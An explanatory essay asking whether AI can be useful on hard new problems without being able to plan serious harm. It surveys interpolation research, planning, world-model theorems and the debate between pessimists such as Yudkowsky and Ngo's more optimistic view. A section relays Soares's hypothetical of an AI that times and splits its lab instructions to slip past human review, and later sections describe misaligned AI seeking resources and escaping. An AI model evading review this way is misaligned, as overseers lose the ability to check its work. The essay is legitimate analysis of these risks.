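# Is there a stable middle ground between interpolation and novel planning in AI?

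## What interpolation, recombination and planning mean

AI systems learn from examples. Some produce minor variations on what they have seen, while others solve problems that nobody had solved before. People in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend, have long disputed whether there is a safe middle ground, where a system is inventive enough to help with hard new problems but unable to come up with new ways of doing serious harm. If such systems exist, people could use them for medicine, or for alignment research itself, without first settling what goals an AI has. If they don't, every system useful on hard new problems must also have the right goals, and building a weaker one would not postpone that work. *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*, an online essay on the pessimistic side, holds that there is "nothing in-between",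 and that taking the ability to plot out of a brilliant engineer is like building an AI that can drive red cars but not blue ones.

Part of the disagreement is about words. People on both sides often mean different things when they say AI is "just interpolating" or "really planning".

### Interpolation

In geometry, interpolation means handling a new point inside the convex hull of the training examples, and extrapolation means handling one outside it. Each example is a point with one coordinate for every number needed to describe it, so a greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels is a point with 784 coordinates. The convex hull is the smallest region without dents that contains all the examples. On a flat sheet, it is the shape of a rubber band stretched around pins. Any point inside the hull is a weighted average of the examples.

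This definition is natural but close to useless for modern AI. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) starts from a theorem about random points in a *d*-dimensional ball. As *d* grows, the chance that a new point lands inside the convex hull of *N* earlier ones goes to 1 if *N* is above 2^(d/2)/d, and to 0 if *N* is below it. That threshold is about 11 trillion examples at 100 dimensions. At 784 dimensions it is around 10^115, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

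Real images don't fill a ball evenly, so the three researchers also measured what share of test images lay inside the hull of the training images. In standard collections of handwritten digits and photographs, that share fell exponentially as they took more pixels into account. They then repeated the test on the internal representation of a neural network already trained on photographs, because a network could be interpolating there rather than among raw pixels. At least 90% of test images lay inside the hull when they used 10 of the network's 512 internal dimensions, but with 30 dimensions the share was 14% for the digits and 1% or less for the photographs.

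This happens because volume in high-dimensional space concentrates near the boundary, as *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) notes. In a ball of 100 dimensions, 99.4% of the volume lies in the outermost 5% of the radius. A new point almost always lies beyond the old ones in some direction.

Under the strict definition, a program that recognises an ordinary handwritten 7 is extrapolating. People who call a language model a mere interpolator don't mean to deny this. Balestriero and colleagues concluded that the field needs a better geometric definition that matches how well systems perform.

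Bonnasse-Gahot (2022) replied in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks* that earlier work had looked in the wrong space. The last layer of the networks in that study had 128 neurons, but eight numbers, sometimes four, were enough to reconstruct its activity without losing accuracy. In that smaller space, nearly all the test images fell inside the convex hull of the training examples. With 16 numbers, only about half did, and distance from the nearest training example predicted mistakes much better than whether an image was inside the hull. These were small image classifiers, so the result is weak evidence about the limits of today's language models, but it suggests that people who spoke of "interpolation" meant closeness to the training examples.

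*Perturbation is All You Need for Extrapolating Language Models* (2026) uses another definition, which counts anything within the support of the training distribution as interpolation. The support is roughly the set of inputs that could have appeared in training. By this definition, hardly anything would count as new for a model trained on much of the internet, because almost any text could have appeared in its training data.

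Kimuya, Mwadulo and Kinyua (2026) still use the hull in *The Novelty Horizon, H_N* to argue that language models cannot extrapolate to new discoveries. They had a language model generate readings for a short-circuit experiment and compared them with real measurements. The generated numbers fitted Ohm's law far too closely to have come from instruments, which they blame partly on the task lying outside the hull of the training data. But nearly everything lies outside the hull, including many tasks that models do well, so that can't be the explanation. One circuit is also weak evidence for a claim about all discovery, and AI's record in mathematics contradicts that claim.

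A looser sense is closer to what alignment writers mean. *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* gives the example of a model that reads "vulpnftj = -1", then "3 + vulpnftj =", and answers 2. The model has surely never seen that variable name, but it has seen many variables and applies a familiar procedure to the new one. The essay describes this as adapting in known ways.

From here on, interpolation means keeping the structure of an example already seen and changing its details within the range that the examples cover. Recombination, which machine learning researchers also call compositional generalization, means joining parts of different examples in an arrangement that none of them had. The essay calls both "just interpolation" because it pictures a language model as a vast stock of modules that snap into new configurations. The difference matters because a system that can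 recombine can handle many more new problems than one that can't.

### Grades of novelty

In *Computer Models of Creativity*, the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden (2009) distinguishes three ways of arriving at a new idea. Combinational creativity combines familiar ideas in unfamiliar ways, as when William Harvey described the heart as a pump. Exploratory creativity works within an accepted set of rules and finds things no one had noticed, such as another molecule of a known type. Transformational creativity changes the rules, as when Kekulé proposed that benzene was a ring. Chemists had until then taken organic molecules to be strings of carbon atoms, and his proposal opened up a new branch of chemistry.

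*Measuring Combinatorial Creativity in Large Language Models and Humans* (2025) classifies move 37 by AlphaGo, the Go program that beat the champion Lee Sedol, as exploration, and relativity and non-Euclidean geometry as transformation. *Universe of Thoughts* (2025) restates combination, exploration and transformation as operations in a search. Combination changes where the pieces of a solution come from, exploration changes the candidate solution under fixed rules, and transformation changes which solutions are allowed.

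These grades measure how far a result is from what existed before, not how good or dangerous it is. Boden points out that most of what great scientists do is exploration, and that Shakespeare's images are combinations. The boundary between the top grade and the one below it isn't sharp either, since any change of rule, however trivial, makes something possible that wasn't before.

Boden also distinguishes ideas that are new to whoever has them from ideas that are new in history. A harmful plan needs to be new only to the system that produces it, and perhaps not even that, whereas a cure for a currently incurable disease has to be new in history. Solving the hardest problems therefore seems to require more novelty than causing harm does, which slightly supports the pessimists.

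### Planning

The textbook chapter *State Spaces* lists the parts of planning in computer science: a set of states, a starting state, the actions available in each state, a function that returns the state resulting from taking an action in a given state, a test for whether a state meets the goal, and a criterion for how good a solution is. A planner uses the result function to work out where different sequences of actions lead, scores the outcomes, and picks a good sequence. For a plan of two actions, with result function *f* and starting state *s*, it looks for the actions *a* and *b* that maximize score(*f*(*f*(*s*, *a*), *b*)).

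The textbook version of planning assumes that the planner knows exactly what each action does. In practice, the planner has to use a learned approximation, called a world model, and the accuracy of that model limits how good its plans can be.

The definition keeps the score separate from *f*, which does not include the goal. Replacing the score, called retargeting, therefore produces a planner for a different goal with the same knowledge of the world. The definition also doesn't require a system to act on its plans, so a system that writes a plan for a person to carry out is still planning. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) uses "agentic planning" more narrowly, for systems that both make and execute plans.

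### Ten thousand plans

Suppose a robot has ten possible actions and its job takes four steps. That makes 10 × 10 × 10 × 10 = 10,000 possible plans. Its trainers have demonstrated 200 of them, all of which do the job.

A lookup table stores those 200 and plays one back. If the job never changes, that may be all anyone needs.

A recombiner cuts the demonstrations in half and joins the opening of one to the ending of another. In reinforcement learning (RL), where systems learn from rewards, this is called "stitching". *Graph-Assisted Stitching for Offline Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes it as joining segments of different trajectories into ones that the dataset lacks. If the 200 demonstrations contain 40 different openings and 50 different endings, joining them freely makes 2,000 plans, 1,800 of which nobody demonstrated. A stricter recombiner joins two halves only where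 both demonstrations pass through the same situation. With five possible situations at the halfway point, each with eight openings leading in and ten endings leading out, it can make 5 × 8 × 10 = 400 plans. Smaller pieces allow more combinations. If the pieces are single actions, and every action appears in each of the four positions, the recombiner can produce all 10,000 possible plans.

A recombiner can easily write down a plan, but it has no way to tell which of its plans work. A searcher adds this ability by running each candidate through the result function and scoring the outcome. Some RL methods have part of this ability. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a system trained purely to imitate sequences may not reliably produce a combination that no single demonstration contains in full. Methods that learn a value for each situation sometimes can, because the value of a good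 ending spreads backward to the situations that lead to it.

Now suppose the goal changes, and 30 of the 10,000 plans, scattered at random with respect to the old goal, achieve the new one.

| System | Plans within reach | Expected number that achieve the new goal | Can it pick them out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | 200 | 0.6 | No |
| Careful recombiner | 400 | 1.2 | No |
| Free recombiner | 2,000 | 6 | No |
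| Searcher | 10,000 | 30 | Yes, given a new score |

The lookup table will most likely contain no useful plan for the new goal. The free recombiner has about six good plans somewhere among its 2,000. The searcher needs a new score but no new demonstrations. The arithmetic is the same whether the new goal is benevolent or malicious.

Russek, Momennejad and colleagues (2017), in *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms*, simulated this contrast in mazes based on classic rat experiments. In one test the reward appeared in a new place, and in the other a barrier blocked the usual route. A learner that stored only how good each location was failed both tests until it retrained, while a learner with a model of the maze passed both immediately. The paper describes the difference as categorical rather than a matter of learning speed.

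They also studied an intermediate method, the successor representation, which stores how often each location leads to every other. Multiplying these stored expectations by the rewards gives the values. The method copes when the reward moves but fails when the barrier goes up. So intermediate planners do exist, but this one has the wrong kind of flexibility for safety, because it adapts readily to a new goal but not to a new obstacle.

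The example has only four steps. At 20 steps there are 10^20 plans, too many for any machine to try, so a searcher needs good hints about where to look. Plan length also affects how many plans can count as novel. Here, a novel plan is one that works and is neither in the training data nor a small variation on something in it. If a small variation means a change to one step, each four-step plan has 36 close neighbours, and the 200 demonstrations with their neighbours could cover up to 7,400 of the 10,000 plans, which leaves little room for novelty. At 20 steps, they cover at most 36,200 of the 10^20 plans.

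The definition follows a measure from *Roll the dice & look before you leap* (Nagarajan, Wu and colleagues, 2025), which turned Boden's first two kinds of creativity into small tests for language models. In one test, a model sees triples, each made of two siblings and their parent from a hidden family tree, and has to produce more. Its score is the share of its outputs that are valid, absent from the training set and not repeats of each other. Models trained to predict one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time scored worse and memorised more than models trained to predict several at once. This kind of novelty can be counted, though the researchers admit that it is far simpler than what real problems demand.

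### What would count as a stable middle ground

A system's capability is what it could do if someone directed it to, and its inclination, which the research literature mostly calls "propensity", is what it tends to do. In *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) show that the chance of success on a task rises steadily with capability, whereas a system can have too much or too little of a propensity. For example, when offered $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30, or a 1% chance of $500, a very timid system takes the first and a reckless one takes the third, though the second pays most on average. They found that measuring both capability and propensity predicted performance better than measuring either alone.

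In the robot example, capability lies in the search and the result function, and inclination lies in the score. A searcher that only ever receives harmless scores will only ever produce harmless plans, but it isn't a middle ground, because it could plan harm if given a different score. The claim that a middle ground exists is about capability, and it is hard to show that a system lacks a capability. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) acknowledges that current tests are generally not enough to rule out a given harmful ability.

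A stable middle ground has to meet three conditions. The system must be useful on new problems, so a lookup table does not qualify. It must be unable to produce new plans that would cause serious harm; a robot that could work out how to block a corridor would not violate this condition. Both conditions must still hold after modest changes: some further training, a larger version of the same design, or combination with other software.

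The recombiner has trouble with the last condition. On its own, it might meet the first two if a person sifts its suggestions and the parts don't combine into anything dangerous. But if someone attaches a separate program that predicts and scores results, the combined system searches over everything the recombiner can write down, which neither part did alone. Doing useful work may also change the system. *Without fundamental advances, misalignment and catastrophe are the default outcomes* argues that a system doing hard new science has to pick up new facts and skills as it works, so its abilities by the end are not the ones that were tested at the start.

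Even the pessimistic *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* grants that there may be, in theory, a small margin in which a generally intelligent system is still too weak to overpower people. It adds that developers would find that moment very hard to catch, and that a few more training steps could carry the system past it, so this middle ground would not be stable.

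## The argument that useful and harmful planning come together

Pessimists expect any safe margin to be small because they think the same machinery produces useful and harmful plans. One of the best known is Eliezer Yudkowsky, who made the comparison between red and blue cars. He co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on AI alignment.

A system trained to drive red cars also learns to drive blue ones, even if it never sees one, because steering, braking and judging distance work the same way in both. Yudkowsky claims that training finds this general skill before it finds a way to drive only red cars. He doesn't claim that a red-only driver is impossible, since someone who understood the system thoroughly could presumably build one. He also thinks it makes sense to ask for a system that can drive blue cars but refuses to, though the refusal would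 come from its inclinations and not from a lack of skill.

He sees the same pattern in human evolution. Natural selection favored ancestors who were good at chipping flint handaxes and outwitting one another. The resulting brains could also build nuclear power stations, even though that ability was never selected for.

Yudkowsky also has a strict standard for usefulness. He expects several groups to build dangerously capable AI within a few years of the first group to do so, so he counts a safe system as useful only if people could use it to stop the others. He gives a sponge as an example of something that is safe but can't do this. Someone can accept his whole argument and still find plenty of uses for weak AI, such as translation or help with spreadsheets.

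### The argument in steps

Raemon (2022), in *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, notes that Yudkowsky often fits his arguments to whatever is confusing the person he is talking to. That makes the whole case hard to find in one place. Pieced together from several writers who share his view, it runs roughly as follows:

1. The problems that most need solving, such as curing cancer or aligning a very capable AI, allow an enormous number of courses of action. Few of these work, and nobody can write down the right one in advance.
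2. To solve such problems reliably, a system has to search over plans, predict what they lead to, and choose by the result.
3. The search methods that training finds are general, so they also work for goals that never came up in training.
4. Plans that do serious harm are among the plans that the system can search, and many of them score well even on harmless goals.
5. Therefore, a system that can find the useful plans can also find harmful ones.

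### Why hard problems call for search

Peter Barnett and Jeremy Gillen defend the first two steps at length in *Without fundamental advances, misalignment and catastrophe are the default outcomes*. MIRI hosts the paper, but the views are only Barnett and Gillen's. They consider projects on the scale of the Manhattan Project or a cure for cancer, where people can describe what success would look like but can't list the steps needed to achieve it.

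Each project meets obstacles that nobody foresaw. An engineer designing a fusion rocket might find that a batch of steel is too weak and have to renegotiate with the supplier or find another one. A system could in theory store a response to every possible obstacle, but working them all out beforehand would take an impractical amount of computing, and the system would fail at the first obstacle missing from its list. Storing the goal and working out a response when an obstacle appears takes less computing. Barnett and Gillen conclude that an AI that has got past a hundred obstacles on the way to a goal will probably get past the next one of a similar kind. This ability makes the AI useful, but it is also worrying, because a safety rule that stands between a system and its goal is an obstacle too.

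Barnett and Gillen call such a system approximately consequentialist. They define a goal as consequentialist if, once you know the outcome, learning which actions led to it tells you almost nothing more about whether the system achieved the goal. "Cure this patient" is such a goal, but "always act kindly" is not, because you have to look at the actions themselves. They accept that real systems will mix both kinds of goal, and that being goal-directed is a matter of degree. They also grant that AI can be both safe and economically useful at easier tasks, such as writing fairly simple code, but they doubt that this kind of AI could speed up research dramatically (around thirtyfold).

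How much the second step proves depends on what "search" means. In the broad sense, search is any process that tries many candidates and keeps what works. When good solutions are rare, something like this is hard to avoid, and natural selection does it without foresight. But a chess program also searches in this sense, and it can find only chess moves. As a commenter on Raemon's dialogue points out, people can build chess AI safely because they can describe the whole space it searches and say exactly what counts as winning.

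The argument depends on a narrower kind of search, over courses of action in the real world, with predictions about people and things. Most of Barnett and Gillen's examples involve this, but proving Fermat's Last Theorem doesn't obviously do so. They note that a mathematical AI would have to explain very complicated results to humans, and might need to invent new concepts to do so. That is a reason to want an AI mathematician that understands its readers, but an AI could find a proof and have a computer check it without that understanding. Yudkowsky has conceded that a superhuman theorem prover might be much easier to build safely. So the second step is strong for big projects in the open world but weak for problems that can be stated completely in formal terms.

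### What a general agent has to know

Planning requires predicting the results of actions. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that, under certain assumptions, a system cannot reach its goals by well-trained reflexes without such predictions.

Their world has a finite number of states and at least two actions. The chance that a given action in one state leads to another never changes, and every state can be reached from every other. The agent sees the full state, receives a goal, and always does the same thing given the same circumstances and goal. Goals are sequences of up to *n* simple steps, such as "be in this state next" or "get to this state eventually", and can include alternatives. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine or find an engineer and report the fault. For every such goal, the agent's chance of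 success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, where δ is its failure rate.

Given all this, anyone who can pose goals to the agent and watch its choices can work out how its world behaves. If *P* is the true probability that some action leads from one state to another, the observer can find an estimate *P̂* whose error satisfies

|*P̂* − *P*| ≤ √( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

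In the proof, an observer offers the agent bets. Suppose that turning a handle opens a valve some fraction of the time, and the observer wants to know that fraction. The agent can either press the left button and aim for the valve to open at most *k* times in the next 100 turns, or press the right button and aim for it to open more than *k* times. A competent agent picks the likelier outcome. If it presses the right button when *k* is 35 and the left when *k* is 45, the valve opens about 40% of the time. The observer can infer this from the agent's choices, so the agent must contain the information.

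The bound tightens as the goals get longer. For an event with a probability of one half and a failure rate of 10%, the error is at most 0.075 when *n* is 101, and at most 0.0075 when *n* is 10,001. Even an agent with a failure rate of 90% has to be accurate to within about 0.022 at the longer length. Even an unreliable planner therefore needs good knowledge of the world to make long plans. By contrast, Richens and colleagues showed that an observer can recover nothing informative from an agent that is optimal only at goals about the next moment.

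*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose partly at random and see only part of their surroundings, provided the failure rate is below one half. The estimate is less precise for agents that randomize, but they must still learn about their world. The paper also shows that the theorem holds for agents competent at a smaller set of goals, each with only two alternatives.

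These results support the second step of the pessimists' argument. They rule out one candidate for a middle ground, an agent that reaches many different multi-step goals without having learned what its actions do. An agent that can reach such goals has learned this even if its design includes no explicit world model, and someone could extract that knowledge and give it to a separate planner with a different goal.

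But the theorem doesn't establish the third step, that training produces general methods, because it assumes an agent that already accepts a wide range of goals. It shows that an observer could compute a world model from that agent's behaviour, which is a fairly weak sense of having one. It doesn't show that the agent searches. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that people use the term "world model" for many different things, and that even a policy for choosing actions can count as implicitly containing a model.

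The theorem also covers only the world in which the agent is competent. An agent that could reach any goal on a chessboard would have to know how chess works, but it could know nothing about chess players. An agent also needn't know about rare events. If something happens once in a thousand tries, then with *n* at 101 and a failure rate of 10%, the permitted error is 0.0047, nearly five times the event's probability.

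The assumption that every state is reachable from every other matters even more here. It excludes anything irreversible, and the proof relies on repeating an action many times, which is impossible if the action wipes out humanity. So the theorem doesn't show that a general agent would know how to cause the harms that worry pessimists most, although an agent that understands how the ordinary world works might well be able to work out how to cause them.

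### Whether training finds general methods

The comparison with cars works because a car's colour has nothing to do with how it drives. The difference between a useful plan and a harmful one is equally superficial for a planner's search, but not always for its predictions. The planner's score is separate from its predictions, so the same search works for either goal. The predictions depend on knowledge, and only some knowledge serves both. Knowing how a virus evades the immune system helps with both vaccines and weapons, but a harmful plan may also involve getting past a security guard, and knowing how proteins fold doesn't help with that. The comparison is therefore convincing when the harmful plan needs only knowledge that the useful work also needs, and much less convincing when it needs something else.

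Thane Ruthenis rejects this division, arguing in *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* that general intelligence is binary, so a system either has it or lacks it. Ruthenis compares it to Turing-completeness, the ability to carry out any computation that any computer can, given enough time and memory. A machine that falls just short of it can't make up the difference by running faster. Ruthenis also compares it to probability theory, where a few simple requirements on sound reasoning leave only one set of rules. Ruthenis thinks general intelligence is likewise a single algorithm for modeling anything from chemistry to geopolitics, and that any mind able to cope with the whole world must contain it.

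This algorithm needs a goal each time it runs, because otherwise it has nothing to work out. Ruthenis concludes that useful creativity, general intelligence and goal-directedness are the same thing under different descriptions, and that a design with one but not the others is incoherent. This holds even for mathematics, because a system that can invent a new field must be able to master objects unlike any it has met before, and that ability is also what it needs to invent deception.

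In 2023, Ruthenis believed that language models lacked this algorithm. In this account, their modules cover nearly everything people have thought of, but only training can add new ones.

A commenter on the essay used its Turing analogy against it. The threshold for Turing-completeness is so low that Rule 110 reaches it just by updating a row of black and white cells based on each cell and its two neighbours. If general intelligence is like that, neural networks might have crossed the threshold in the 1990s, and people would have been working with general systems ever since. The commenter added that planning, strategy games and language had all once seemed to need some general core, but engineers had built systems that could do each without one. Ruthenis answered that if there were no true generality, animals would often succeed by methods that people couldn't understand, and they don't. This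 is some evidence that human understanding is very broad, but it doesn't show that the breadth arrived all at once.

AI's results in mathematics since then are a bigger problem for the binary thesis. Ruthenis described language models' ideas as stale variations on what people had already produced, but systems built on language models have now solved famous open problems. If those systems are below the threshold, systems below it can do valuable new work. If they are above it, people have studied general systems without losing control of them, which Ruthenis expected to be very difficult. Barnett and Gillen's argument doesn't have this problem, because they treat goal-directedness as a matter of degree.

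Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, worries about AI that keeps learning without new data from humans. Human brains have hardly changed in 100,000 years, but in that time people went from stone tools to nuclear weapons with no outside teacher. They kept coming up with ideas, discarding the ones that made no sense and building on the rest. In early 2025 Byrnes thought that language models could do little of this, and that they improved only because people kept supplying better data and training methods. An AI that could do it would keep gaining abilities that its developers' tests didn't cover.

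Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, another alignment theorist, argues that such a mind would also become harder to understand as it learned. A new idea can change what older ones do, just as editing one function in a program changes the behaviour of all the code that calls it. Benson-Tilsen allows for exceptions, such as a perfect chess program. Nobody could follow every position it examines, but it is easy to see that it will win any winnable game and do nothing else.

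Byrnes and Benson-Tilsen give good reasons to doubt that a safe system would stay safe if it kept learning on its own. A developer could still switch that learning off, but the system would then be less useful. How much less useful is an empirical question, and the answer probably varies a lot between fields.

### Danger in the plan itself

In Raemon's dialogue, a lightly fictionalized conversation with the alignment researcher John Wentworth, the danger lies in the plans themselves, before any agent chooses or carries one out. Wentworth claims that if every possible plan for curing cancer were ranked by how likely it is to work, most of the plans near the top would involve gathering power and resources, because these help with almost anything. He also claims that most ways of gathering them are bad for people. It takes little information to specify "get whatever resources the goal requires"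 and a great deal to specify everything that humans care about.

Suppose a cautious researcher builds an oracle, an AI that only answers questions, and asks it for plans, intending to read them and throw out the bad ones. According to the dialogue, the researcher may not be able to tell which plans are bad, and may have to read an enormous number before reaching a good one. Yudkowsky makes a related point about planners that consider only hypothetical situations. If one is given a description of the actual world as its hypothetical, it produces plans that work in the actual world.

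Nate Soares, who has long worked with Yudkowsky at MIRI, argued in the comments that the world is too large and chaotic for anyone to write out a complete plan in advance. Suppose a research project takes 30 experiments in a row, each with three possible results. A plan that covered every case would have about 200 trillion branches, and each would need its own account of what the results meant. A scientist can instead wait for the actual results and think about those, which is the sense in which Soares calls reasoners "a way of compressing plans".

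An oracle asked to do something very hard therefore has four possible outputs. It can report that it found no plan, report that it ran out of time or memory, give a plan that includes running a reasoner, or request a constant stream of observations and give one small step at a time. The first two are useless. In the third case, somebody has to align the reasoner in the plan, and in the fourth, the oracle has become the reasoner. Soares adds that a huge amount of fast trial and error might be enough to cure cancer, but that he knew of no equally easy way to prevent a catastrophe from AI.

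His argument leaves out the possibility that the reasoner could be a person. A plan can contain the instruction "have your best biologists study the result", and people already know how to employ biologists. Other commenters came close to this point when they debated whether a perfect chess book could help a beginner beat Magnus Carlsen, then the world champion. One thought the book might supply a hundred new concepts that each made the game much simpler. Another replied that the beginner would still have to see the board and apply the advice. A plan that relies on human reasoners can only be as good as those humans, so it won't satisfy anyone who needs far more than people can do, but it might be very useful for less ambitious goals.

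A different weakness in Wentworth's claim about the list is that a real system doesn't pick plans from it at random. Suppose a million plans would cure cancer and 990,000 of them would do serious harm. A random choice would be harmful 99% of the time. But if a system trained on human writing is a thousand times more likely to propose each ordinary plan than each harmful one, the chance of a harmful plan falls to 9%. Nobody knows how likely a real system is to propose each kind of plan, and nobody can find out just by counting plans.

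This objection affects only the second half of step 4, the claim that harmful plans often score well on harmless goals. The conclusion about ability doesn't depend on that claim, because if the system can reach harmful plans and predict their effects, someone can find those plans by asking for harm directly.

The conclusion also assumes that harmful plans are no harder to find than useful ones. One commenter suggested that killing everyone should be easy, since humans survive only within a narrow range of temperatures, pressures and other conditions. But people defend themselves, and Barnett and Gillen observe that opponents in a contest look for the strategies an agent has least experience with. A tumour can evolve resistance to a drug, but it can't anticipate the treatment and plan against it, so a system could be good enough to cure a disease and still lose to a competent government.

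### Suppressing harmful thoughts

Even if useful and harmful plans come from the same search, developers might be able to train the system to avoid the harmful ones. Ruthenis thinks this works only on systems with a fixed set of modules, where a developer can find the module for deception and suppress it. In Ruthenis's view, a system that can build new modules will eventually build another that does the same job indirectly, and removing its ability to build modules would also remove its general intelligence.

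Soares tells a story about how this could happen. An AI is designing a new kind of bacterium and sends instructions to a laboratory that humans run. Its developers have trained it to shut down any line of thought that leads towards deception. The AI notices that very long instructions bring long delays. This happens because the operators stop to read the instructions, but whenever the AI's reasoning gets close to this fact, it stops because of its training.

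Another part of the system detects the repeated interruptions and tries a technique that has worked on other stubborn problems. It represents the situation as an abstract network, where the points are operators and the weights on the connections represent how carefully each operator checks. Then it searches the network for a route to the goal, and finds that it should send a dozen short requests first and the long one on a particular weekday. The AI has found a way around human review, and nothing in its reasoning looked like deception. The training never covered abstract networks, and extending it to them might damage the AI's ability to play strategy games or route internet traffic.

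Soares stresses that the details are fanciful. He argues that each technique in the story is useful and innocent by itself, and that avoiding review really would help the AI reach its goal. The better a system gets at noticing useful facts, the more ways it has to notice this one about avoiding review. He sees two solutions. Developers could build an AI whose goals deception wouldn't serve, or they could understand its thinking well enough to catch every new combination. He thinks both are possible but much harder than penalizing deceptive behaviour.

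The story shows well how a filter on particular thoughts can fail, but it is weaker as a forecast. Mark Xu, a researcher who commented on a draft, wondered why the AI would resort to abstract networks rather than something much more mundane. The developers in the story also have only one defence. They could have limited the length of instructions, or varied who reviews them and when, and neither measure depends on recognizing a deceptive thought. But the AI in the story had the ability to deceive all along, and the developers' restraint on using it failed. The story is therefore an argument against making a middle ground through this kind of restraint, but it leaves open whether someone could build a system without the ability to deceive.

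### From ability to danger

Even if every step of the argument holds, the conclusion is about what a system can do, not what it will do. A surgeon, for example, knows how to kill people but almost never does so on purpose. Yudkowsky accepts this distinction. He thinks any safe AI strong enough to be useful in his sense would still be able to kill everyone, so its safety would have to come from how its makers designed it.

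An AI's ability to cause harm is nearly enough for deliberate misuse. The person misusing it also needs access and a way around its refusals, but the AI's own goals hardly matter. Unintended harm requires more than ability. One commenter on Raemon's dialogue proposes the rule of thumb that if someone could deliberately use an AI to take over the world, the AI will probably do so without anyone intending it. The commenter assumes most of what the pessimists need to prove.

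Barnett and Gillen argue that developers shape an AI by rewarding its behaviour, and that many different goals would produce the same behaviour in training. The AI will therefore probably end up with a goal that nobody intended. As it learns, it will meet situations where its constraints no longer work as its makers hoped. They also argue that people won't be able to check years' worth of its research closely without losing most of the speed that made it attractive. They expect a system with the wrong goal to seek resources that humans also need, and to be able to escape and get them.

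All of these premises can be disputed, and the argument about search doesn't establish any of them. If training usually gives an AI goals close to the intended ones, the AI could, like the surgeon, never use its ability to do harm. Barnett and Gillen don't claim that a powerful AI must pursue its goal by any means necessary. They are fairly confident in most of their individual claims but think some sections probably contain mistakes, possibly serious enough to change their conclusions.

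Ruthenis relies on a different premise, that a generally intelligent system will reflect on its own values and may discard the ones it learned in training. People do this when they use exposure therapy to get rid of a phobia, or when a kind person talks themselves into endorsing murder on abstract utilitarian grounds. But people also reflect on their kindness and keep it. Ruthenis calls the process highly unstable and expects it to go wrong by default, yet still leans towards a better-than-even chance that humanity survives.

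## The argument for a safe and useful range of ability

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, agrees with Yudkowsky that an AI of unlimited ability would be very dangerous, but he doubts that AI has to get anywhere near that point to do valuable research. In their written debate in late 2021, Ngo began with AI's past achievements. People once saw chess as the pinnacle of human reasoning, but the program that mastered it was useless for almost everything else. The systems that mastered Go, StarCraft and protein folding were also much less general than people had expected. Ngo predicted that this pattern would continue until AI was superhuman at proving theorems, programming, many office jobs and many kinds of scientific research.

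Success in closed fields like chess is only weak evidence about open ones, so his argument depends heavily on his reasons for expecting the pattern to continue.

### From memorized patterns to general intelligence

In Ngo's view, memorizing patterns and general intelligence lie on one continuous spectrum. To store more and more patterns, a system has to find what they have in common and infer some parts from others. If the patterns come from the real world, the system gradually builds a world model. There should then be many systems in between, with a fair understanding of the world and little ability to take control of it. Ngo admitted that he had been closer to Yudkowsky's view until OpenAI's GPT language models changed his mind, so his theory deserves less credit for fitting those models.

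Yudkowsky agreed that storing more patterns takes some understanding, but he doubted that systems built like GPT-3, the leading language model of the time, could keep deepening that understanding until it matched a person's. Older designs had also got stuck on patterns that were too deep for them.

Human evolution looks like a counterexample to a smooth spectrum, because humans build rockets and chimpanzees don't. Ngo replied that the two species have very similar brains and separated too recently for a major new way of thinking to have evolved. He attributed the gap to bigger brains, small adaptations that make human infants attend to language and copy others, and the rich culture that children grow up in. Chimpanzees never had a culture in which a talent for technology was an advantage, so evolution didn't select for that talent. AI learns from human culture from the beginning, so it can't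 get a sudden boost from discovering it later.

This is a reasonable account of the gap, but a smooth spectrum can still produce abrupt results. Carl Shulman, another researcher in the debate, pointed out that small reductions in the error rate could matter a lot for long chains of reasoning. If a task takes 100 steps and any mistake ruins it, a system that gets each step right 95% of the time finishes 0.6% of such tasks. At 99% it finishes 37%, and at 99.9% it finishes 90%. So a safe range of ability could exist on Ngo's spectrum but last only a short time.

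### What training rewards

A smooth spectrum would offer little safety if the abilities to do science and to seize power always rose together. Ngo expects them to diverge, because developers can train AI on science, whereas evolution trained humans on something closer to seizing power. Our ancestors had to survive in harsh surroundings, in groups that rewarded people who gained power over others. They also couldn't pass on much knowledge through their genes, so each child had to learn about the world, which favored adaptable minds. Evolution hardly selected for scientific ability. Ngo concludes that an AI that does science at Einstein's level should be considerably easier to build than one that is equally good at taking over the world.

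He imagines a species no more intelligent than chimpanzees but as well adapted to abstract reasoning as chimpanzees are to living in a forest. He thinks this species would be better at science than humans, though he concedes this is a strange thought experiment and may not add much.

Yudkowsky agreed that science is easier in this sense. But he thought that people who don't know what science and seizing power have in common will always overestimate how far an AI can get with one before it acquires the other. Ngo replied that ignorance can also lead people to make the opposite mistake of lumping separate abilities together. Yudkowsky agreed that someone who knew nothing about eyes and ears might assume that any creature that can see can also hear. Both biases are real, and neither man could measure which was larger.

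Beth Barnes, another participant, found it plausible that predicting the world and influencing it have much more in common than science has with life among chimpanzees. This is a serious problem for Ngo's analogy. In the robot example, a system that predicts well already has the result function, and someone only has to add a search and a score.

Ngo also suggested that an AI could lack particular skills needed to seize power. For example, developers might train it on experiments lasting hours or days, and it could excel at those but lose track of what it was doing after a week or a month, because nothing in training rewarded a longer memory. Yudkowsky replied that the language model Transformer-XL was trained with a window of about 380 tokens, as he recalled, and then handled about 4,000. He would not have been surprised by another factor of ten. If a skill learned over days stretched that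 far, the AI could stay on course for months.

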